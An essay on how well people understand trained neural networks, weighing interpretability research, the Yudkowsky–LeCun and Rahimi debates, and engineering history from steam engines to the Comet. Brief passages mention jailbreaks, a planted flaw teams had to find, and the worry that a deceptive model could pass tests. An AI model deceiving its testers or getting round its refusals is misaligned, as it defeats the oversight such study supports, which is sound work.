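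Crops are a better match for neural networks. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares training a model to growing a plant, where people choose the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape. Breeding has fed a great many people, and breeders can predict its gains without knowing a single gene. They use the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, h² is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit, and R is the resulting gain. If the parents yield 10 units above average and h² is 0.4, the next generation should yield about 4 units above that average.

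Selecting for one trait doesn't reveal what other traits come with it. American seed companies adopted a type of maize that produced no pollen, so that they wouldn't have to remove the tassels by hand. By 1970 about 85% of the country's maize carried the trait. It also made the plants vulnerable to a strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop, and the companies went back to removing tassels. Geneticists later traced the sterility and the vulnerability to the same gene, so breeders had unknowingly selected for both.

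Machine code can look opaque and still be understood. To divide a whole number by 10, a compiler often produces code that contains no division. The code multiplies by 3,435,973,837 and then drops the last 35 binary digits, which is the same as dividing by 2³⁵ and rounding down. Someone who found that number in a file would find it as mysterious as a weight in a neural network. But it equals (2³⁵ + 2)/10, so the result before rounding is a tenth of the original number plus a tiny excess. For any number that fits in 32 binary digits, the excess is less than 0.025. A tenth of a whole number is at least 0.1 below the next whole number up, so rounding down always gives the right answer. Somebody worked this out before the compiler used it. Few programmers know the proof, but they don't need to because they can look it up.

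The modular-addition network also does well, though on a tiny problem. Suppose somebody deletes the first circle in the worked example, where the network adds 5 and 4 with a modulus of 7. The two remaining circles give a score of 2 to the right answer, which is also 2. They give 0.40 to 5 and 6, −0.28 to 0 and 4, and −1.12 to 1 and 3. So the network should still get the sum right, but 5 and 6 should become the closest rivals, whereas all the wrong answers were tied before. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that deletions in their real network did damage where their account implied they should. A person could probably use the formulas to write down working weights without training the network. But a computer can check all 12,769 sums in a moment, so nobody needs the explanation to trust this network.

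These abilities are patchy for current language models. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but they cannot deduce from the training that it will always refuse them. According to Amodei, the only way to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals, is by trying. Kästner and Crook, two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, note that networks can be flexible and yet prone to unpredictable and catastrophic failure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters "an unsolved problem".

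People do sometimes find a fault and fix it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one case. In late 2024, many chatbots would claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model got this wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these positions, the model answered correctly.

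This is a good diagnosis, but the repair is harder to judge. Turning down a model's sense of dates may well make it worse at dates, and someone would have to test it to find out. "Golden Gate Claude" shows how far such a change can spread. Anthropic amplified one feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researchers could predict that it would talk more about the bridge, but hardly what it would say when asked about something else.

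Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams searching for the flaw knew there was one to find, which is a big advantage.

Interpretability tools are less exact than their feature labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. It also reports that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. An engineer who relied on that label to predict the effect of a repair would often be wrong.

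### The case that nothing is missing

Some researchers reject the idea that there is any ignorance here to explain. The boldest version comes from Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. "Mysterianism" is the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and they regard extending it to machines that people have built as mysticism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

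1. People designed and built neural networks, so they know the mechanistic structure of these networks.
2. They also know what the networks are for, and what function training asks them to approximate, namely one that maps the inputs to the target outputs.
3. Failing to predict or control a system is not the same as failing to understand it. Every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, will do things that nobody can predict, and experts grasp its computational properties all the same.
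4. So it is wrong to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. "Understanding" has no technical meaning in such claims, and the mystery helps to sell AI.

The third premise is right, and people on the other side often forget it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves so chaotically that nobody can predict where it will be in a few minutes. Yet its equations give firm limits on where it can go. Suppose both arms are 1 metre long, the two weights are equal, and someone releases the pendulum from rest with both arms horizontal. Let y₁ and y₂ be the heights of the upper and lower weights above the pivot. Since energy cannot increase, y₁ + y₂ is never above 0. The lower weight is at most 1 metre above the upper one, so y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2y₂ ≤ 1, so the lower weight can never rise more than half a metre above the pivot.

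The pendulum is a poor comparison for a language model. People who understand the pendulum cannot predict its path, but they can rule out some outcomes. Nobody can use a language model's equations to derive a similar limit on what it will write. Amodei raises this problem when he explains why companies keep such models out of safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

The first premise is true of the setup but leaves out the learned configuration. The preprint defends it by noting that a single neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that experts understand well, and suggests that hundreds or thousands of neurons should be no different. The three-neuron network is a counterexample, because changing one weight gave it a different task, and nobody could have worked out which task it had from knowledge of single neurons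 alone.

The preprint concedes one kind of ignorance, about the data a network has compressed and stored. But the data does not determine how a network processes it. The clock and pizza networks learned the same table of sums, and researchers who knew all the data still had to examine the networks to find out which was which.

Robin Hill, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion by another route in Communications of the ACM in 2023. She argues that there was never any reason for a non-human system to use our features, and that people are puzzled because the nodes of a network that recognises dogs do not correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur. People once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect a network to contain nodes for those. We may not even know which features we use ourselves. Hill concludes that the expectation of understanding is flawed,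 and that the network is a "white box" whose results do not fit familiar concepts.

Hill is right that familiarity is the wrong standard for understanding, but engineers don't use that standard. People don't add 5 and 4 by rotating around several circles at once, but one network does, and we can still use the explanation of how it works to answer what-if questions.

### A problem declared solved

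The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the black-box problem had been solved. In a statement quoted by Soares and Yudkowsky, which it sent to the US President in 2023 and later to the UK Parliament, the firm mentioned the worry that the logic behind a model's conclusions is not transparent. It then wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensures the integrity of open-source models. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the statement.

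The argument depends on two premises: that researchers could now see the logic behind a model's conclusions, and that this was enough to ensure integrity. The first was false, and Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known that. The second doesn't follow even if the first is true, because somebody would still have to inspect each model and might find problems. Openness may have made the claim sound plausible, since anyone can download an open model and read every weight.

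Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later admitted under pressure that it was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the statement, that it was "clearly incorrect", and that he did not care much about the issue. Both men made these admissions personally, and as far as Soares and Yudkowsky knew, neither the firm nor any signatory had asked either government to correct the record.

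### The case that a great deal is missing

Amodei opens his essay by telling outsiders that they are right to be alarmed, because "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to. The mechanisms inside a generative model emerge in training, so people grow these systems more than they build them, a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.
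2. For this reason nobody can say, at a precise level, why a model chooses one word over another or why it makes an occasional mistake.
3. Without that knowledge, people struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Testing helps less than usual if the behaviour in question is deceit, much as it is unreliable to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.
4. Interpretability could supply the missing knowledge, so companies and governments should speed it up before models become much more powerful.

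The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, which criticises much of the talk about black boxes, accepts that Amodei's sentence is accurate in context. The article stresses how much people can explain without looking inside a model. In one test, a prompt told a model to act boldly in service of its values, and the model wrote something principled, because models respond to text by generating similar text. That regularity is useful, but it would not have led anyone to expect that a model would behave worse after researchers removed its representations of words like "fake" and "fictional".

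This lack of understanding has precedents, so Amodei also overstates when he calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Maize breeders in 1970 did not know why their plants were sterile, although about 85% of the US crop depended on that sterility. Amodei's footnote lists economies, human evolution and other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

Soares and Yudkowsky want a higher standard of understanding than what experts know about weights, activations and gradient descent. They argue that this knowledge is at the wrong level, like an explanation of a car's differential in terms of quantum fields. The explanation may be true, but someone who asks how the differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears. Their example of the right level is Deep Blue, whose builders could have explained the entire meaning of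 every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. They say interpretability has not reached a thousandth of that understanding, a figure they admit they did not calculate.

The point about levels is sound, but engineering requires less understanding than the Deep Blue example suggests. Engineers can design a steel bridge without knowing the role of every crystal in the steel, because a few quantities, such as stiffness, summarise how the crystals behave together. If researchers found similar quantities for a trained network, they could have all four abilities without knowing what most of the individual weights meant.

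### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different kinds of knowledge. Guest and colleagues are right that experts know how people build networks, what they build them for and how each neuron calculates. Amodei is right that experts mostly do not know what training has put into the weights. Soares and Yudkowsky would agree with both statements. The investors' claim was about the learned configuration, and it was false.

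The charge that mystery helps sell AI also doesn't settle how well anyone understands the models. Amodei runs a company that sells them, and he writes that it hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. But the investors had an interest too, and it led them to claim that the mystery had been solved. Since self-interest has pushed people towards both answers, it is a poor guide to which is correct.

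Researchers disagree about how far off the missing understanding is. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems by 2027. Soares and Yudkowsky guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Neither side explains how to measure this progress, and the hundredfold range in Soares and Yudkowsky's guess suggests that nobody can.

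The deepest disagreement is over whether an engineering-level account exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the Principle of Explanatory Optimism as the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise well, and argues that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Gyges expects that people will not be able to understand the algorithms in some very advanced systems. If a network wastes nothing, the only correct explanation may be the whole network, which is too large for anyone to hold in mind. The evidence so far is mixed and does not simply follow network size. A network with about 225,000 weights turned out to have a short explanation, while Wolfram could not find one for a network with about 100.

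## Whether understanding must come before building

Even if people can eventually understand a trained network, they may not have to before building it. In two well-known arguments, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun used the aeroplane to support opposing views on which should come first. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that someone who wants to build a flying machine needs a concept of aerodynamic lift. LeCun wrote in 2017 that the aeroplane came before the theory of flight. Both remarks are roughly true, because the Wright brothers had carefully measured lift but could not have explained it.

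### Calculators in a world without arithmetic

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a world where people add by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators use a table of sums that experts typed in for numbers from zero to a hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator shows an error. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

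Everyone in this world has a plan for making machines add, but nobody tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store more sums, or to build a machine that learns them by looking at apples or reading the Web. Others want to evolve an adder, scan a brain, or wait until computers are as powerful as brains, which one of them expects to happen on 27 April 2031. One speaker holds the folk view that neural networks are just like the brain, and that people can train them to add "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic".

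The insight they lack is short. An ordinary computer writes a number as a row of 32 binary digits and adds two rows one column at a time. Each column has two digits and a carry, so an eight-line table covers every case, and the computer uses that table 32 times. A table of complete sums for 32-bit numbers would need 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion.

Yudkowsky's argument about AI goes roughly like this:

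1. Nobody knows what intelligence consists of, just as nobody in the story knows what addition consists of.
2. People in this position cannot see what would stop their plans from working, and they mistake this for a sign that the plans will work.
3. Working designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, so a plan that nobody can justify will almost certainly miss.
4. People who want to build an intelligent machine should therefore look for the missing insight instead of a way round it.

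He gives a real example of one insight replacing many failed approaches. If a burglar alarm rings, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary much less likely. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to capture this kind of reasoning, but probability theory handles it directly. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each have a 1% chance of happening on a given day, independently, and that the alarm rings whenever either happens and at no other time. When it rings, the chance of a burglary is 0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50%. News of the earthquake lowers that chance back to 1%.

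The third premise is the weak one. Yudkowsky compares building without understanding to shooting at a distant target while blindfolded, but this comparison leaves out feedback. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the combination tries to open a lock with 20 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If they learn only whether the whole combination is right, they will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ guesses on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, they can turn all the dials together and open the lock after trying at most ten positions.

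Training is more like the lock with the clicks, since the gradient gives a direction for every weight. The comparison makes training look a little easier than it is, because the best value for one weight depends on the others. But it shows how someone can find a very rare solution without knowing in advance where it is.

### Impossible, wasteful or dangerous

It is unclear how strong a claim Yudkowsky was making. In the 2007 essay, he comes close to saying that building without understanding is impossible: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

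He was more careful a year later in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), which lists five ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. One is to buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. He writes that the belief behind such plans is "not necessarily false". He says two of the methods, duplicating a brain part by part and evolving an AI, would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He doesn't say the same of neural networks, and when someone asks whether he uses them in his own work, he answers "I think emphatically not."

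The 2008 essay makes three other complaints. Working without insight is slow and tedious. People who promise results without insight have no grounds to expect them, like an alchemist who can't explain why his recipe should produce gold. And if somebody did succeed, they "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". So by 2008 he thought building this way was possible in principle but inefficient and unsafe. In 2012 MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted a summary that goes further than the essay by saying that anyone who wants to make actual progress has to understand what they are trying to make.

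Yudkowsky published the essay during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who was even more dismissive of the folk view. Hanson called the idea that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". He thought that an AI would need a great deal of content, and that its makers would have to find a way for it to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows. He was right that such a system would need a lot of human knowledge, but language models get it by training on raw text, which he thought wouldn't work.

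### What evolution and trained networks show

Natural selection produced minds without understanding anything. It kept whichever variations left more descendants, and after roughly 600 million years of animals with nerve cells, some of them could do arithmetic. This refutes the claim that building a mind requires understanding minds first, and Yudkowsky accepted this argument.

Evolution also supports his worry about safety. Selection produced human minds by favouring whatever led to more offspring, yet people use contraception. Someone who knew only the rule of selection would have had trouble predicting that.

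Trained networks are a harder test of his argument, because people built them deliberately and within a few decades. The speaker who wanted to train networks was right about addition itself. The one who wanted a machine to read the Web was also right, since language models have learned to add from mostly ordinary text.

Some readers have concluded that the parable has aged badly. One points out that addition is much simpler than language, so learning language in order to add is absurdly roundabout. But intelligence may be a collection of many abilities, including language, in which case learning from text is a sensible way to achieve it. On this reading, the parable applies to intelligence only if intelligence has a simple underlying principle, as addition does. When Hanson objected that some systems are just "a mass of details", Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a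 separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time.

His defenders say that he was attacking bad reasons for optimism and never predicted failure. They argue that resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to expect success, even though success came. This is a fair reading of the 2008 essay, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2007 one, where he wrote that clever ideas for getting round one's ignorance "somehow" "never work".

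A better defence is that gradient descent makes up for the missing understanding with data and computation. The extra computation can be very large. Training the network that learned addition modulo 113 took about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is more than 20 billion times the roughly 25,000 operations that a program applying the rule needs to fill in the entire table of 12,769 sums, with one addition and one remainder for each sum.

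That comparison is possible only because people already understand modular addition. Nobody knows how to write a translation program by hand that works as well as a trained network, so nobody can say how much computation an understanding of translation would save. The builders of modern networks also knew more than the characters in the story. They didn't know what intelligence consists of, but they knew a good deal about starting weights, step sizes and which architectures learn well from which data.

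The people in the story could perhaps have learned arithmetic afterwards by studying the weights of their trained network, as Nanda and colleagues studied theirs. But those researchers recognised the method because they already knew trigonometry. People who had never heard of a cosine might have looked at the same circles for a long time without recognising it.

Yudkowsky still holds the more general part of his view, that a mystery is only something people have not worked out yet. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of the supplement to his book with Soares, compares intelligence to life, which once seemed entirely different from atoms and molecules. If that is right, people can come to understand intelligence, but it doesn't follow that they have to understand it before they build it.

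### The charge of alchemy

The second argument began at a leading machine-learning conference in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award for an old paper he had written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy, and the audience gave him a 40-second ovation.

Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy without meaning that it failed to work. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But they also believed they could turn cheap metals into gold, and later scientists had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi worried because people were starting to use machine learning in healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

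Rahimi was mainly complaining about gaps in researchers' knowledge of how to train networks, though people often read this as a complaint about black boxes. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) separates his complaint from the problem of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions. In the online version, *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), Rahimi says he is talking about "an entire field that's become a black box". François Chollet, then also at Google, gave the example of learning rates, which researchers tuned by pet methods without knowing why one method was better than another.

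LeCun and many others took Rahimi and Recht's criticism as a demand for more mathematics. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht replied that they mainly wanted better experiments, like those physicists run to explain a complicated system one piece at a time. They wanted people to stop treating "because it worked" as a sufficient reason, but they were not asking anyone to invent more slowly.

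One of their own examples shows what they were after. In the talk, Rahimi described a training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and he presented it as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague then found the cause. The optimiser was Adam, which keeps a running average v of each squared gradient g² and corrects it after t steps:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

corrected v = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

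β₂ is usually 0.999. If the computer stores only eight binary digits of it, the closest available values are 0.99609375 and 1. If the software cuts off the extra digits, β₂ becomes 0.99609375 and training can continue. If it rounds to the nearest value, β₂ becomes 1, and the correction divides by 1 − 1ᵗ, which is zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, so it is poor evidence that gradient descent is fragile. They also gave two cases in which merely changing the order in which the computer added numbers led training to a very different solution.

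They also suggested why training seems to work so reliably. Practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it and drop the ones it can't train, so the architectures in common use are those that suit gradient descent. A different optimiser that reduces the training error faster may do worse on new examples, because nobody selected the architecture to suit it. For the sufficiency claim, this means that a standard architecture is "roughly right" partly because other people have already discarded the wrong ones.

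### What better experiments found

In 2018 Rahimi and several collaborators followed up with a paper on how poor experiments had harmed the field. Their main remedy was the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. They also wanted researchers to report results for every setting they tried, and to break those results down to see whether a gain in one area came with a loss in another.

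In one of their examples, described in Hutson's article, other researchers removed most of the complexity from one of the best translation systems, and the simpler version translated English into German and French better and more efficiently. The description fits the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and kept the attention mechanism of earlier translators while dropping their other main machinery. If so, the architecture behind today's language models came from discovering which parts were unnecessary. Conversely, Ferenc Huszár, then at Twitter, said that a method's core idea can be technically flawed while all its good results come from tricks added on top.

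Batch normalisation shows how such an experiment can correct an explanation. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers changed, an explanation Rahimi had criticised in his talk. In 2018 a team at MIT tested this explanation by adding random noise after the normalisation, so that the inputs shifted again. The networks still trained about as well, so the explanation was probably wrong. By then, engineers had been using the method successfully for three years.

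Some of these complaints are now out of date. Work on the edge of stability and μP has taught people much more about learning rates since Chollet complained about them. But measuring whether a system works has become harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), by Cukierski, colleagues and D. Sculley, who also wrote the 2018 paper with Rahimi and others, describes the testing of generative AI as "at a crisis point". People can type almost anything into these models and get almost anything back, and there is often no single right answer to compare it with.

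### LeCun's reply

The day after the talk, LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. His argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding is valuable, but so is inventing new methods and tricks.
2. Working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples are the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer.
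3. This is to be expected, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.
4. Insisting on theory first does harm. Neural networks had no guarantee of finding a good solution, so researchers abandoned them for over ten years, although they worked well in many situations.
5. People who are unhappy with the lack of theory should therefore work on it, and not insult those who have not produced it yet.

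The fourth step describes a serious harm, if LeCun is right about the cause, though small datasets and slow computers probably contributed too. Rahimi and Recht also hadn't asked for what that step describes. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post by another researcher, says that LeCun argued against points Rahimi didn't make, but it calls LeCun's points about the roles of tricks, evidence and theory important.

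LeCun compared researchers who use only methods they have theory for to someone looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* answers that this is sensible if the aim is to learn the terrain, since people can start with the simplest case and work outwards. Its author, who teaches cryptography, also compares that field's early period to alchemy. The comparison is apt, since people often trusted a cipher only because they could not break it themselves, and the German forces kept trusting Enigma while the Allies were reading their messages.

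LeCun also doubted that anyone would find simple theorems specific to neural networks. Synced quotes him comparing the networks to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and have no general solution that anyone can write down. But aeronautical engineers have learned much from approximate solutions, so his example is more encouraging than he seems to have intended.

### The steam engine

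LeCun's second step is a claim about history, and the steam engine fits it well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824. But Newcomen's engine depended on a seventeenth-century discovery, that air presses on everything with great force. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum.

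James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, had to repair a small model of this engine in the 1760s. It ran for only a few strokes, although its boiler seemed large enough. Watt measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold. The cold water cooled the metal along with the steam, so most of the next load of steam went into reheating the cylinder.

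Watt also measured how much heat steam carries, and found that it could heat about six times its own weight of well water to boiling. Modern figures give a ratio of 5.99, since condensing a kilogram of steam releases 2,257 kilojoules and heating a kilogram of water from 10°C to 100°C takes about 377. His result puzzled Watt, and he took it to the chemist Joseph Black, who had already discovered that boiling water absorbs a large amount of heat without getting hotter.

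Watt's solution was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. His engines burned between a quarter and a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine doing the same work. He had no theory of thermodynamics, but he had correctly worked out, with numbers, where the heat was going, and he knew what every part of the machine was for.

After Watt's patent expired in 1800, engineers in the Cornish mines kept improving the engine by experiment. From 1811 they published monthly reports comparing how much work each engine got from a bushel of coal, and the average roughly tripled by the 1840s. Hardly any of this progress depended on Carnot, whose book few people had read. It is perhaps the best historical case for LeCun's side, because the engineers achieved so much by sharing results and copying whatever worked.

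Carnot's theory gave engineers something that the reports could not, which was a limit. In its modern form, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine using steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) cannot exceed 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. Watt's engines managed about 3%. Raising the steam to 200°C lifts the limit to 34%. So an engineer who knows the formula can tell that hotter steam is worth pursuing, and that no improvement to the valves will ever get a low-pressure engine past 16%.

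In a later case, theory came before the engine. Rudolf Diesel learned about Carnot's limit as a student, and in the 1890s he tried to design an engine that came as close to it as possible. His first design was unworkable and he had to give up the ideal cycle, but the engine he tested in 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work.

### The aeroplane

The Montgolfier brothers launched their balloons in 1783 believing that smoke, rather than heat, made them rise. Their success shows that people can fly before they understand flight, though there is less to get wrong with a balloon than with an aeroplane.

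When the Wright brothers built their first gliders, they used a formula that others had worked out:

L = kSV²C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wings in square feet, and V is the speed through the air in miles per hour. C depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the density of air. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

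They spent that autumn finding out why. They built a wind tunnel from a wooden box six feet long and tested up to 200 model wings in it. Their balance set the lift on each model against the push of the same wind on flat plates, so an error in the wind speed cancelled out. They concluded that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was about 50% too high, and that 0.0033 was closer. They also found that the published values of C did not apply to wings shaped like theirs.

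An error of this size could have kept them on the ground. The aeroplane they flew in December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. If C is 0.5, the calculated takeoff speed is 24 miles per hour with the old value of k and 30 with the new one.

The tunnel also showed them that long, narrow wings work better than short, wide ones. Their 1901 glider had wings 22 feet long and 7 feet from front to back, and the next year's were 32 feet by 5. Ludwig Prandtl explained the advantage in 1918 with a formula for the drag that a wing creates by producing lift:

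C_drag = C²/(πA)

Here C is the lift coefficient in its modern definition, and A is the length of the wing divided by its width. The Wrights had raised A from 3.1 to 6.4, so this drag should have fallen by about half (ignoring the effect of the upper and lower wings on each other). A designer can use Prandtl's formula to work out the benefit of any other shape without building a model of it.

The Wrights had what Yudkowsky said they would need, in the sense that they could calculate how much lift a wing would give. LeCun is right that they did this before anyone had a useful theory of why wings produce lift. They also treated the propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and calculated its thrust in advance almost correctly. Practising with gliders had taught them how to control a machine in the air.

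Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, came closer to the folk view. In 1896 he flew a small unmanned aeroplane for over half a mile. He then built a similar one about three and a half times as large, with a 52-horsepower engine, four times as powerful as the Wrights'. It crashed on launch twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Making a structure 3.5 times larger in every direction multiplies its weight by about 43 but the cross-section of its spars by only 12. People still argue about whether the frame or the launching gear was to blame, but in either case the larger, more powerful version of a working design failed.

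### The other examples

LeCun's remaining cases are more mixed. Spectacle makers had been grinding lenses for about three centuries without a good theory of how lenses form images when the first telescopes appeared in 1608. Johannes Kepler published such a theory in 1611, along with a design for a better telescope. Theory could also hinder building. Newton came to believe that nobody could make a lens telescope free of coloured fringes, but opticians were selling such telescopes by the end of the 1750s.

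Radio came long before information theory, as LeCun says, but after the theory of radio waves, so whether the device or the theory came first depends on which theory one means. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi sent signals with them in the 1890s. Similarly, Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

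The list also leaves out cases where theory came first. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, and nobody would have built it without a theory of chain reactions. "Almost always" is therefore too strong, but LeCun's examples do show that people often build useful things before they can explain them, which is enough to support his argument.

### What the precedents support

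The historical record strongly supports the possibility claim, which neither Yudkowsky, in his second essay, nor Rahimi, in his talk, denies. The record gives much weaker support to the sufficiency claim. Watt succeeded, but other inventors built engines that are now forgotten, and Langley's aircraft failed even though its design seemed roughly right to well-informed people at the time.

The precedents also differ from neural networks because nobody designed the parts of a network's learned configuration. Watt lacked a theory of heat and the Wrights lacked a theory of lift, but they had designed every part of their machines and could say what it did. LeCun's examples are a good answer to Rahimi's complaint about the theory of training, but a weaker answer to concerns about what is inside the trained network, for which plant breeding is a closer precedent.

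History mostly counts against the folk view that understanding is dispensable. Carnot's limit, Prandtl's formula and Kepler's telescope all gave people something they could use, and LeCun himself says understanding is a good thing. These cases can't prove that understanding learned configurations would be as useful, since nobody has shown that a comparably short theory exists.

The deployment claim gets the least support. Steamboats worked well enough to transform travel on American rivers, but between 1816 and 1848 over 200 boiler explosions on them killed more than 2,500 people. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute to study the problem. Its researchers disproved a popular theory that boilers exploded because water inside them turned into hydrogen, and they measured how heat changes the strength of boiler metal. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests and regular inspections,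 and deaths fell but did not stop. The knowledge that made boilers safer was mostly about metal and water levels, and Carnot's theory would have been little help. Making a machine safe can therefore require quite different knowledge from making it efficient.

Good test results can mislead. The Comet, the first jet airliner, went into service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Its makers had put a section of the cabin through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But they had earlier checked the strength of the same section at twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal in a way that made it last longer, so the result did not apply to the aircraft carrying passengers. Investigators found the weakness by putting a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raising the pressure inside until the cabin tore at about 3,000 cycles.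 A better test exposed the fault, and it took some knowledge of metal fatigue to see why the first test had missed it.

Yudkowsky had a similar objection to testing AI. During the 2008 debate he wrote that testing is not a solution, because the situations in which people test a system are not drawn from the same distribution as those in which it will later act. Hanson asked why people would learn nothing useful from testing and monitoring such systems as they develop, and slowing down when necessary. The Comet partly supports both views. This part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether networks can be trained without understanding, so their success since then has not weakened it.

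## What counts as a working system

A neural network can work in test conditions and fail in real ones, a problem that dates back at least to early self-driving cars. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while a computer recorded the view from a camera and his responses to it, and then let the network take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that he later found the network had been using the grass beside the road to tell which way the road went, which is why it failed at the bridge.

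Whether this network worked depends on the standard. There are at least three:

1. The system passes a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data, which means new examples of the same kind.
2. It holds up under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing.
3. It does what its makers intended, for the reason they intended.

Pomerleau's network drove well on roads like those it had learned from, but it failed at the bridge. Even when it drove perfectly, its steering depended on the wrong feature of its input, the grass. Anyone who knew this could have predicted trouble on bridges, in car parks and in snow without testing the network there.

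Pomerleau called this opening the black box, but he did it by showing the network many images and watching how it responded. He needed to know what the network relied on, and he could find out without tracing its computations. That is a point in favour of the folk view, as long as somebody thinks to show the right images before a failure like the one at the bridge.

### Equal scores, different networks

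Networks can pick up a wrong clue because it helps on the training data. One network trained on photographs to diagnose skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink would have helped any network trained on those photographs. Nguyen's example is image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

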